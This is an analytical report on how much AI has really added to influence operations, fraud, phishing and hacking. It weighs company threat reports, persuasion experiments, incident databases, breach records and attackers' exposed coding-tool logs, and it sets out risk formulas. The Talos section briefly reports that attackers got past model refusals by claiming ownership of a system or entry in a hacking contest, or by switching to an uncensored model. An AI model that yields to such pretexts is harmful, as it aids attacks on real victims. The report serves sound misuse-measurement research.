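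AI probably saved the agency a great deal of work. If a human writer could produce eight such articles a day, the whole collection would have taken about 1,100 working days, or five years. But AI can't have added much to the agency's audience before the ban, because the agency had hardly any audience. This is one of the few situations in which a case study can put an upper limit on uplift without showing what would have happened if AI hadn't been used.

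The agency designed the articles to raise its sites in search rankings, which takes time, so the audience might have grown later if Anthropic had not intervened.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The model and the operators were the same, so neither can explain the difference. OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main cause. The posts may also have differed in quality, but a popular account evidently gave a propagandist an advantage that better text could not easily replace.

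### High reach does not imply high uplift

The size of an operation's audience limits how much AI can have added, but it doesn't show that AI added anything, because the operation might have reached the same people without it. The table compares the main cases.

| Operation | What AI mainly produced | What carried it to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Its own sites and fake accounts | Two |
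| Iranian comment campaign | Batches of short comments | Social media | Two |
| Fake Israeli think tank | Promotional posts | Social media and Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Central African radio | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | An FM station and local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian article campaign | Polished articles and pitches to editors | About a dozen real publications | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports | News media and a politician | Five |

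According to Anthropic, the Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic supplied material to the radio station Radio Lengo Songo every day. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, found that the Wagner Group had created and funded the station in 2017, years before chatbots could have written its scripts. The station would have had listeners even without AI-written material.

Claude may still have made the station cheaper to run. The propagandist used it to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic's evidence for uplift in management and writing is much stronger than its evidence for uplift in reach.

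The think tank, the International Burke Institute, used even less AI. OpenAI saw the operators use its models to generate social media posts promoting the institute's website, but the models did not write the website's articles. Of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Copying takes no more effort than generating text, and it gave the operators real scholarship to display.

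In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign in Latin America that it calls "Dark Clark." The operators claimed that in May they had sent schools a forged email in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI gave the campaign a high rating, Category Five, because a political figure had responded, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

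The people behind a Russian influence operation mostly used ChatGPT to report their work to a superior. They paid unwitting researchers to write for their front organisation, the Social Research Center, and OpenAI identified more than 60 of the centre's articles (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). OpenAI likened the centre to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. ChatGPT first appeared in 2022, so that precedent suggests that Russian operatives could build such a front without it.

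AI may have mattered more in other parts of the campaign. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt denials. In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Such fakes were a minority of the operators' AI use, but they could have done more harm than all the internal reports. But somebody could have written a short script by hand, so the uplift may have been small even here.

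The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their own reports are poor evidence of what they achieved. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims "cannot be taken at face value". OpenAI confirmed that the Bandera stories had appeared in the press, but that doesn't prove that every earlier step the operators claimed took place.

### The Iranian articles

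AI probably contributed more to the Iranian campaign in the same OpenAI report, although that campaign had a lower rating. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors. Small and medium publications ran almost 100 of them. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but as Johnson notes, the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

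Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut". It helped them write English that real publications accepted. He thought a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. He said the Russians in Dark Clark used AI to save work. If he is right about both, the Russian campaign got less uplift from AI even though it reached further.

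Linvill's judgement is plausible, but the Iranians might have hired a fluent English editor instead of using AI. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm, which could presumably have paid for one. The uplift would then be the money and time saved by not hiring an editor, unless good editors were unwilling to work for an Iranian propagandist.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which OpenAI rated only Category Two. They used the same model for both, so access to AI can't explain why the articles did better. Real publications gave the articles an audience and some credibility. OpenAI found that, among the 30 influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

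The ratings of influence operations don't clearly show that AI propaganda is becoming more effective. In May 2024 OpenAI rated none of its first five cases above Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures impact, and found that its services had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. The later Category Four and Five ratings may reflect operators who had better ways to place stories, or investigators who looked at different kinds of operation. Operators may also have paid for some placements. OpenAI found that Latin American news sites had published ChatGPT-written articles from a probably Chinese operation, and that one site had marked its article as sponsored.

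### What persuasion experiments measure

Unlike case studies, experiments can measure whether AI-written propaganda changes readers' minds. The experiments' results depend heavily on the comparison group.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 8,221 Americans. Some read articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, some read articles on the same themes by GPT-3, an early language model, and a control group read neither. In the control group, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4 percent of those who read the originals.

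GPT-3's propaganda raised readers' agreement with its claims by about 19 percentage points over no propaganda, about 4 points less than human propaganda did. A government that already employs propagandists would therefore not have become more persuasive by switching to GPT-3, although it could have saved on salaries. A group with no writers might have gained the full 19 points if it could find readers.

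*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes much larger tests of newer models. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with a model that argued for one side, while a control group did not. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference.

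The models optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and a little over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for television-style political adverts. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

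The two studies of conversation give strong evidence that talking to a model can change political opinions. Neither included a group that talked to a skilled human campaigner, so they don't show that AI persuades better than a person would. Cost may matter more for propaganda, since few campaigns can afford to have people hold a long private conversation with every voter.

### Why an effect in an experiment may not appear in a campaign

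Researchers pay participants to read an article or talk to a model, but a propagandist has to find an audience and hold its attention before persuading it. To see how these steps combine, suppose two campaigns each target a million people, one through an unknown website and the other through a national broadcaster. A tenth of those who see the message pay attention. Human-written text persuades 10 percent of those who pay attention, and AI-written text persuades 12 percent.

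| | Unknown website | National broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the message | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| People who pay attention | 100 | 30,000 |
| Persuaded by human text | 10 | 3,000 |
| Persuaded by AI text | 12 | 3,600 |
| Added by AI | 2 | 600 |

AI raises the number of people persuaded by a factor of 1.2 in both campaigns. That adds two people on the unknown website, from 10 to 12, and 600 through the broadcaster, from 3,000 to 3,600. Using the broadcaster instead of the website multiplies the number by 300. If the propagandist could not have run a campaign at all without AI, the baseline is zero and everyone persuaded counts towards AI's effect, but on the unknown website that is still only 12 people.

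Real audiences also differ from participants in experiments. People who follow a pro-Russian Telegram channel probably agree with much of it already, so there are fewer people to persuade. Opponents respond to the propaganda, and part of any effect fades over time. Most of the published operations produced articles, posts and broadcasts, so results from experiments with conversations would overstate their likely effect on each reader.

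Those results are more relevant to the Iranian opposition group that impersonated an activist in private chats, because it used a model to converse with targets who had a reason to pay attention. They may also be relevant to fraud, which often relies mainly on long private conversations.

### Fraud

The network of deceptive dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report used more than 4,700 AI personas and reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The operation was large, but the amount of money those people lost is unknown. The losses would total about $6,000 if one in 200 people had paid $50, or $1.25 million if one in 20 had paid $1,000, and the published numbers are compatible with either. The harm also went beyond money, since some users had confided in the fake people about serious illness.

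AI clearly replaced a lot of labour. If a human worker had spent 20 minutes on each of the 25,000 people, the chats would have taken about 8,300 hours, which would have required roughly 50 people working 12 hours a day for the fortnight. But criminals were already running fraud on this scale with human workers. The uplift in money stolen depends on whether this network could have recruited that many workers and whether they would have persuaded as many people to pay.

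A small experiment suggests that human staff might have done worse. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), participants exchanged messages for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, without being told which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent complied with its requests, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. Unlike the political experiments, this one compares AI directly with the labour it would replace. However, it was too small to give a precise estimate, and an experienced scammer working for a commission might do better than the study's operators.

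The measured uplift from AI in phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal logins or money, differs with the baseline. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
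| Generic phishing email, used as the control | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human editing | 56% |

The click rate for AI-written phishing emails was 42 percentage points higher than for generic ones and no higher than for emails written by experts. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the comparison with experts is nearly 30 points, so either could still have a considerable advantage. AI could greatly help a criminal who used to send everyone the same clumsy email, but it would mainly save time for a team that already researched its targets. Victims who click must still enter a password or send money before they lose anything.

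In a later test, Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for them (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). The test had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it can't show how much AI added.

Like propagandists, scammers have to reach people before they can persuade them. OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that aimed social media adverts at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist passed the men on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. OpenAI considered the targeted adverts a key driver of engagement. More generally, it judged that how a scam was distributed played a significant role in its success, however much the scammers used AI.

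OpenAI wrote that this network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, and OpenAI could not verify either figure. OpenAI also gave the value of a demand for 20.5 million Indonesian rupiah as $12,000, but the sum was worth about $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates.

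Banks and payment companies could supply much of the missing data. If an AI provider found a scam and gave them the account numbers in its logs, they could count the victims and add up the payments. If they did the same for scams run by human workers, investigators could compare the money taken per person contacted and per worker, but would need to allow for differences in the victims and the adverts.

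## What independent incident records add

Outside the AI companies, editors catalogue news reports of harm from AI, security firms investigate break-ins, and regulators count the breaches that organisations report to them. These records could confirm what the AI companies describe or reveal misuse they missed, but some rely on the companies' own reports.

### Three databases built from public reports

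The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into a numbered incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human editors. It has a wider scope, because a controversy can qualify even if nobody has shown that harm occurred.

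The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software retrieves news events tagged with AI-related terms, and language models classify them. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. In mid-September 2026 the OECD site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in total, but within days it also showed about 17,048.

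That total overstates the number of harmful events. For their study of securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged duplicates across all three databases. This left 6,129 incidents from the OECD, about a third of its published total, and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined.

The share of incidents that involve malicious use depends on which incidents a catalogue accepts. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 AI Incident Database incidents from May to November 2025 and put 81 of them (61 percent) under misuse. The figure is rough because the category also covers employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and the paper elsewhere names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures.

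Among the AIID's 346 incidents for 2025, 179 involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to TechRound (2026).

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share in a catalogue limited to AI agents. Only 110 of its 487 records (23 percent) were real attacks or attempts, including attacks on the agents themselves. More than half were flaws or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, and these almost never involved actual harm.

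### What news coverage leaves out

Deepfakes probably dominate the AIID partly because people can see or hear that something is fake. A victim of a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it, and a journalist has little reason to report a stolen $300. Databases built from news will therefore miss much of the routine fraud and hacking that fills the companies' threat reports. Huwyler makes a similar point about biased algorithms, which organisations can often keep secret.

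A few prolific publishers can also shape the statistics. Kumar and colleagues considered the most relevant records to be those where a generative AI system had itself acted, and 24 percent of these involved actual harm. When they removed the records from a single website, the share rose to 31 percent. Without the ten largest sources, it was 40 percent.

Growth in a database is hard to interpret for the same reason. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 148 from May to July. New entries may reflect more harm, but they may also reflect closer press coverage of AI or editors working through a backlog. Some incidents that Atherton (2025) listed for an earlier quarter happened before that quarter began.

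The OECD tries to account for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents by all AI news events, and finds that the share has fallen. But this share does not measure how often AI causes harm. If there were 50 incidents among 1,000 AI news events one year and 80 among 2,000 the next, incidents would have risen by 60 percent while their share fell from 5 to 4 percent, perhaps because companies had announced more products.

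Insurers could supply some of the missing cases, because they pay for losses that never reach the news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), proposes that insurers combine their customers' private records with public data in a shared incident database. The database would still leave out uninsured people and businesses, and it would record AI's role only if somebody had investigated it.

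### How company reports become database entries

GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, appears in both the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD monitor. The AIID entry, *Incident 1263*, lists 34 reports. One is Anthropic's announcement, and the other 33 are news articles, nearly all about that announcement. None comes from a victim or from an investigator with separate evidence.

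The AIID's editor handled this fairly, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and including articles by sceptics. But the entry contains mistakes. One of its 34 articles opens with the claim, since corrected by Anthropic, that Claude made thousands of requests per second. An automatic classifier filed the campaign under disinformation, surveillance and influence, so a researcher counting cyberattacks by category would miss the best-known one. The incident is dated 13 November, when Anthropic published its report, although the company had detected the activity in mid-September.

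The OECD monitor uses less human judgement to catch such problems. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) presents the campaign as established fact and doesn't attribute the account to Anthropic. The software grouped dozens of news articles under the summary, including some about an unrelated test of Claude's political bias. A language model's explanation of why one article counted as an incident misreported the roughly 30 targets as about 30 successful infiltrations. Its explanation for another article acknowledged that some experts were sceptical but still classified the event as an incident because of the "reported successful intrusions".

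What counts as one incident varies widely. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* treats the whole of Anthropic's August 2025 threat report as a single incident with three sources, again Anthropic and the press. The report's table of contents lists about ten operations, including the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, the sale of AI-written ransomware and a romance scam bot. Together, these count as one incident, the same as GTG-1002. The OECD monitor sometimes merges events with even less in common. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026) combines a Google report on hacking with false rumours about natural disasters in a Chinese county.

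Automatic summaries can also turn a correlation into a claim about uplift. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) states that hackers more than doubled their attacks "by integrating the AI model DeepSeek". The summary cites unnamed cybersecurity researchers for this claim but gives no estimate of what the hackers would have done without DeepSeek.

The entries on GTG-1002 in the AIID, the OECD monitor and MITRE's catalogue of attacks are useful for finding sources, including critical ones, but they repeat Anthropic's report and so add no evidence that the campaign happened as Anthropic described. A reader who counts the report and these three entries as four independent confirmations could greatly overestimate the evidence. If one report triples the odds that a claim is true, four independent reports would multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), but one report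 and three copies of it multiply them only by 3.

### What breach records show

Breach investigators start from the victim's side, so their records don't depend on whether an AI company wrote about the incident. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, most of them between late 2024 and late 2025.

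The report's section on AI relies instead on Anthropic's data about people it had acted against. The executive summary gives a median of 15 techniques without mentioning Anthropic in that passage, so someone who read only the summary could easily take the figure as a finding about hackers in general. Because the figure comes from Anthropic's data, it can't serve as an independent check on Anthropic's claims about how attackers use Claude.

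Verizon's breach data include one change that people have linked to AI. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, ahead of stolen passwords. Verizon wrote in a press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI was helping attackers exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, went further in the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which attributes 31 percent of breaches to AI-assisted attacks. But Verizon's figure includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI.

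Other figures in the same report suggest a simpler explanation. The median organisation had 50 percent more critical flaws to fix than in the previous year. Organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent, and the median time to fix them completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers would have had more opportunities even if none had used AI. AI may have helped them take those opportunities, but the breach records can't show how much.

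Breach records give better evidence of what victims lost. In Verizon's data, ransomware was involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent, but 69 percent of ransomware victims didn't pay. The median payment fell slightly, from $150,000 to $139,875. These figures give no sign that AI had made each extortion more profitable by late 2025. AI could still have increased the number of victims, but this is hard to judge from Verizon's totals because they also depend on who contributes data.

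Security companies that respond to attacks publish figures specifically about AI, but these can be hard to interpret. CrowdStrike, for example, reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025, according to News Times (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and that the number of groups using AI rises from 20 in the first year to 38 in the second. Attacks by AI-enabled groups then rise from 200 to 380, or 90 percent, while the total stays at 1,000. The reported figure would be much stronger evidence of uplift if CrowdStrike compared the same groups in both years and included groups that hadn't adopted AI.

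### Files that attackers left exposed

In 2026, Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network equipment company Cisco, found a more direct source in the logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep on the user's own computer. Some attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, along with their tools and stolen data, as a Talos researcher explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

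The files don't depend on an AI company noticing the misuse or choosing to publish it. They also cover models from several companies and uncensored models that no company monitors. For some operations, they contain both the attacker's instructions and the results, as in these four examples.

| Operation | What AI did | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and keys by a French speaker | Turned public research on a software flaw into tools for scanning and theft | 9,180 systems on the target list, data from 54 |
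| Attacks on Telegram apps by a Spanish speaker | Found and exploited flaws | One app's database copied, with over 1,300 users |
| Password guessing by a Brazilian Portuguese speaker | Wrote, ran and repaired the guessing tool | About 1.9 million guesses, no successful login |
| Cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers by a Turkish speaker | Managed servers and fixed code, with no recorded link to the mining tools | Up to 582 machines mining at once |

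The mining case shows how easily someone could credit AI with harm it didn't cause. Most of the accessible machines in the main part of the operation still had the default password, and none of the recovered conversations connects AI to the mining tools. But the operator used AI throughout the same server environment, and the mining earned money. An AI company that saw this account could truthfully report that a criminal with hundreds of hijacked machines relied on its model.

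Failures are also easier to find in independent records than in company reports. The Brazilian operator's password attack failed, although some of this person's work may have been legitimate security testing. Another operator had AI build a system for sending bulk email, then spent much of the recorded time having the AI fix problems that its earlier changes had caused.

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Beginners could make malicious tools that worked to some extent but struggled to improve them, while experts built highly effective ones. This doesn't show that experts got more uplift, because Talos, like the AI companies, had no record of what anyone would have achieved without AI.

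Talos also found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Attackers often only had to claim that they owned a system or were in a hacking contest. When a model refused to attack the Telegram apps, the operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The logs of the company whose model refused would probably not have shown what the operator did after the refusal.

Talos's sample has its own selection effects. People who expose their files online are careless almost by definition, so if Talos and the AI companies describe similar attackers, this may be partly because both miss the careful ones. People who use a chatbot through its website may not leave such logs. Talos also did not publish the number of logs or operators it studied, so readers cannot calculate how common any behaviour was.

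### Harm without a view of the AI

The companies' reports describe AI's part in detail but seldom the harm. Independent incident records have roughly the opposite weakness, because victims know what they lost but usually have to guess whether AI was involved, based on the attacker's speed, the style of the code or odd mistakes.

Those clues are ambiguous, and some uses of AI leave no trace in a victim's records, so investigators' expectations can affect their conclusions. If they assume that most attackers now use AI, they will attribute more attacks to it, and the official share of "AI-assisted" attacks could rise even if attackers' behavior stays the same.

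Attackers' own files can connect AI companies' records with victims' records, but Talos could only study those it happened to find. AI companies and victims could make this connection more reliably by comparing details they had both recorded, such as server addresses and the times of particular commands. Even then, as in the Russian hotel campaign, the combined records would not show how many victims the attackers would have reached without AI.

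### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

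Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The number of skilled hackers can't have grown eightfold in half a year, so if attacks really rose that much, something must have let attackers do far more with the skills they had, or let unskilled people join in. Cheap AI agents would do both, and the British agency's description fits this explanation well. It also suggests that much of the increase came through open models and resold accounts, which AI companies monitor poorly or not at all.

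But the Japanese figure counts reports, and one break-in can produce many of them. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If two break-ins of that size had each led to 200 reports in Japan, the 830 reports would represent 432 separate break-ins. That would still be about four times the spring rate, but half the increase in the raw count.

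Other causes could produce a similar jump. Criminals may have discovered a flaw in a widely used product, or one group may have concentrated on Japan for a few weeks. News about AI attacks may also have led organisations to check their systems and find older breaches. The British report makes a cause confined to Japan less likely, but it gives no figure for "a marked rise", and a single international campaign could have affected both countries.

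The regulator could test some of these explanations with data it may already have. Better AI for attackers should not increase reports of lost laptops and misaddressed letters. If those reports also rose by 50 percent, organisations were probably reporting more incidents of every kind, and the increase in attacks would be closer to fivefold than eightfold. Sorting the break-ins by method would show whether one software flaw accounted for most of them. If break-ins rose across many unrelated products and methods, AI would be a more convincing explanation, especially if the affected organisations' records showed that agents were involved.

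Even if AI caused the entire increase, comparing October with the spring would not measure its full effect, because attackers were already using AI in the spring. The comparison would measure what newer, cheaper or more widely available AI had added since then. It would also combine the effect of existing attackers becoming more productive with the effect of new people starting to hack. This combined figure is the useful one for estimating harm to a country, but it isn't the uplift to a typical attacker.

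## How to combine the evidence into a risk estimate

The harm a country suffers from misuse depends on how many attempts people make, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. The extra harm from AI is the product of these three factors with AI, minus the same product without it:

extra harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × success rate × harm per success, without AI)

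Murray and colleagues built nine models of cybercrime in this way, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker per year. They call growth in the total number of attempts "volume uplift" and growth in the success rate "efficacy uplift". Most controlled trials measure something close to efficacy uplift, so they can miss a large increase in harm from volume.

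In an invented example, criminals in one country try to extort companies 100 times a year, succeed 10 percent of the time and cost each victim $50,000. The table shows three ways AI might change the total cost.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10% | 10 | $500,000 |
| The same criminals work faster | 300 | 10% | 30 | $1,500,000 |
| Unskilled newcomers join in | 500 | 3.6% | 18 | $900,000 |
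| The criminals work faster, but defenders use AI too | 300 | 5% | 15 | $750,000 |

If AI only lets the same criminals work faster, harm triples. A trial that gave each participant one target and counted break-ins would find a 10 percent success rate both with and without AI, and therefore no uplift. That result would be correct for success per attempt, but it would miss the increase in attempts. Counting how many targets each person gets through in a week would capture part of that increase, but the trial could never show how many people would take up crime because AI had made it easier.

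Newcomers can even lower the average success rate of attacks while increasing the total harm. In the example, they make 400 attempts and succeed in 2 percent of them, which lowers the average success rate from 10 to 3.6 percent but adds eight victims. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm from AI-enabled attacks, similarly assumes that AI attracts less skilled people to the most difficult intrusions and that most of these people fail. It is therefore safer to apply the formula to each group of attackers separately and add the results than to use one average for everybody.

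The estimate should also include defenders' use of AI. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. If that help halves the success rate of attacks, tripling the number of attempts raises harm by only 50%.

Some evidence suggests that volume has mattered more than efficacy so far. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon judged in its 2026 breach report that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but added that this might already be out of date. In Murray and colleagues' models, however, none of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the extra harm, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts would increase the risk of arrest. But an AI model playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for most of those scenarios in 2025, before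 cheap agents had spread. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, fully autonomous agents could let one person launch orders of magnitude more attempts.

### What each source can supply

No single source can fill in the formula. The table compares what the main ones usually contain.

| Source | AI's role | Outcome | Counterfactual | Denominator | Real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
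| Case studies | In detail | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Banned-account data | In summary | Rarely | No | Only the accounts studied | Yes |
| Controlled trials | Yes | On test tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident databases | As the press described it | Often | No | No | Mixed with accidents and demonstrations |
| Victim data | Rarely | Yes | Only from earlier years | Reported incidents, seldom attempts | Yes |

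Controlled trials and victim data complement each other best, because trials measure the difference AI makes to volunteers on an exercise, while victim data record what real attackers achieve. Case studies can't replace either, but they show how real attackers use AI, which helps in judging whether a trial tested the right thing.

Adding more incidents to a database doesn't supply the missing data. Kumar and colleagues say their registry of agent incidents has no denominators or comparison systems, so nobody can use it to estimate failure rates or causal effects. They started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, but they note that finding the same event several times doesn't show how many events went undisclosed.

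A rate can also have several reasonable denominators. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* discusses this for medical AI, where the rate of harm depends on whether one divides by AI-assisted decisions or by all patient visits in which an AI system was active. Similarly, if 100 accounts make 2,000 hacking attempts on 500 organisations and break into 20 of them, the success rate is 20 percent per account, 4 percent per organisation and 1 percent per attempt, which is the rate the formula requires.

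### Putting ranges into the formula

An estimate can start with a specific scenario drawn from case studies, including who attacks whom and which steps AI performs. Victim data from before the spread of AI give a baseline. Trials then suggest how much AI changes the success rate. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is better to use than the raw rates, because an exercise may be much easier or harder than attacking a real network.

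The risk estimate depends heavily on which trial it uses, and data on banned accounts can help with that choice. Guru and colleagues found that 80 percent of the 832 accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. For hackers like these, RAND's retest with an agent is probably a better guide than its original trial with chatbots, even though the retest included no novices.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the extra harm from extortion of small companies. The analyst is unsure about every factor, so gives each one a low, a central and a high value. The numbers here are again invented.

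| | Without AI | With AI, low | With AI, central | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total harm | $40 million | $19 million | $64 million | $240 million |
| Extra harm | | −$21 million | $24 million | $200 million |

Harm per success falls in the central estimate because cheaper attacks make poorer victims worth robbing.

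The full range, from a $21 million reduction to a $200 million increase, is too wide to be of much use, and it exaggerates the uncertainty because all three factors are unlikely to be at their highest or lowest together. If the factors vary independently and each has a one in ten chance of being near its maximum, the chance that all three are is one in 1,000. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) address this with simulation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They ask experts for a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to estimate how often each result occurs.

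The table also shows that this analyst would learn more from a good count of attempted attacks than from another trial of success per attempt. With the other factors at their central values, total harm runs from $32 million to $128 million over the range for attempts, and from $51 million to $96 million over the range for the success rate.

Experts seem to have the same difficulty with real estimates. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the factors in one of Murray and colleagues' models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. The AI model that stood in for experts estimated quantities up to 70 percent lower than the specialists did, and the increases in total risk implied by the two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray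 and colleagues sensibly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Victim data can provide a check on the estimate. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, one of its assumptions is probably wrong, or defences have improved more than expected. The check is weaker for a prediction like the central one above, because losses can easily rise or fall by 60 percent for reasons unrelated to AI.

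### What one more case says about frequency

A newly published case can be weak evidence that such operations are becoming common, though people often treat it as a sign that they are. Suppose each operation has a 30 percent chance of becoming a published case. If there are 10 operations a year, the chance that at least one case appears is 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If there are 1,000, it is almost 100 percent. Someone who thought 10 and 1,000 equally likely, and then learned that a case had appeared, should raise the probability they give to 1,000 from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

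The number of published cases would be better evidence of how many operations there were only if the chance of publication stayed the same. At a 30% chance, 10 operations would produce about three published cases and 1,000 would produce about 300. But a company that publishes only its most notable cases, and has the staff to write up a dozen, will publish about a dozen in any busy year.

A single published case is more informative if publication is known to be rare. If each operation had a 0.1 percent chance of being published, at least one case would appear in 1 percent of years with 10 operations and in 63 percent of years with 1,000. But readers don't know the chance of publication. They would expect three published cases from 10 operations with a 30 percent chance each, and also from 3,000 operations with a 0.1 percent chance each.

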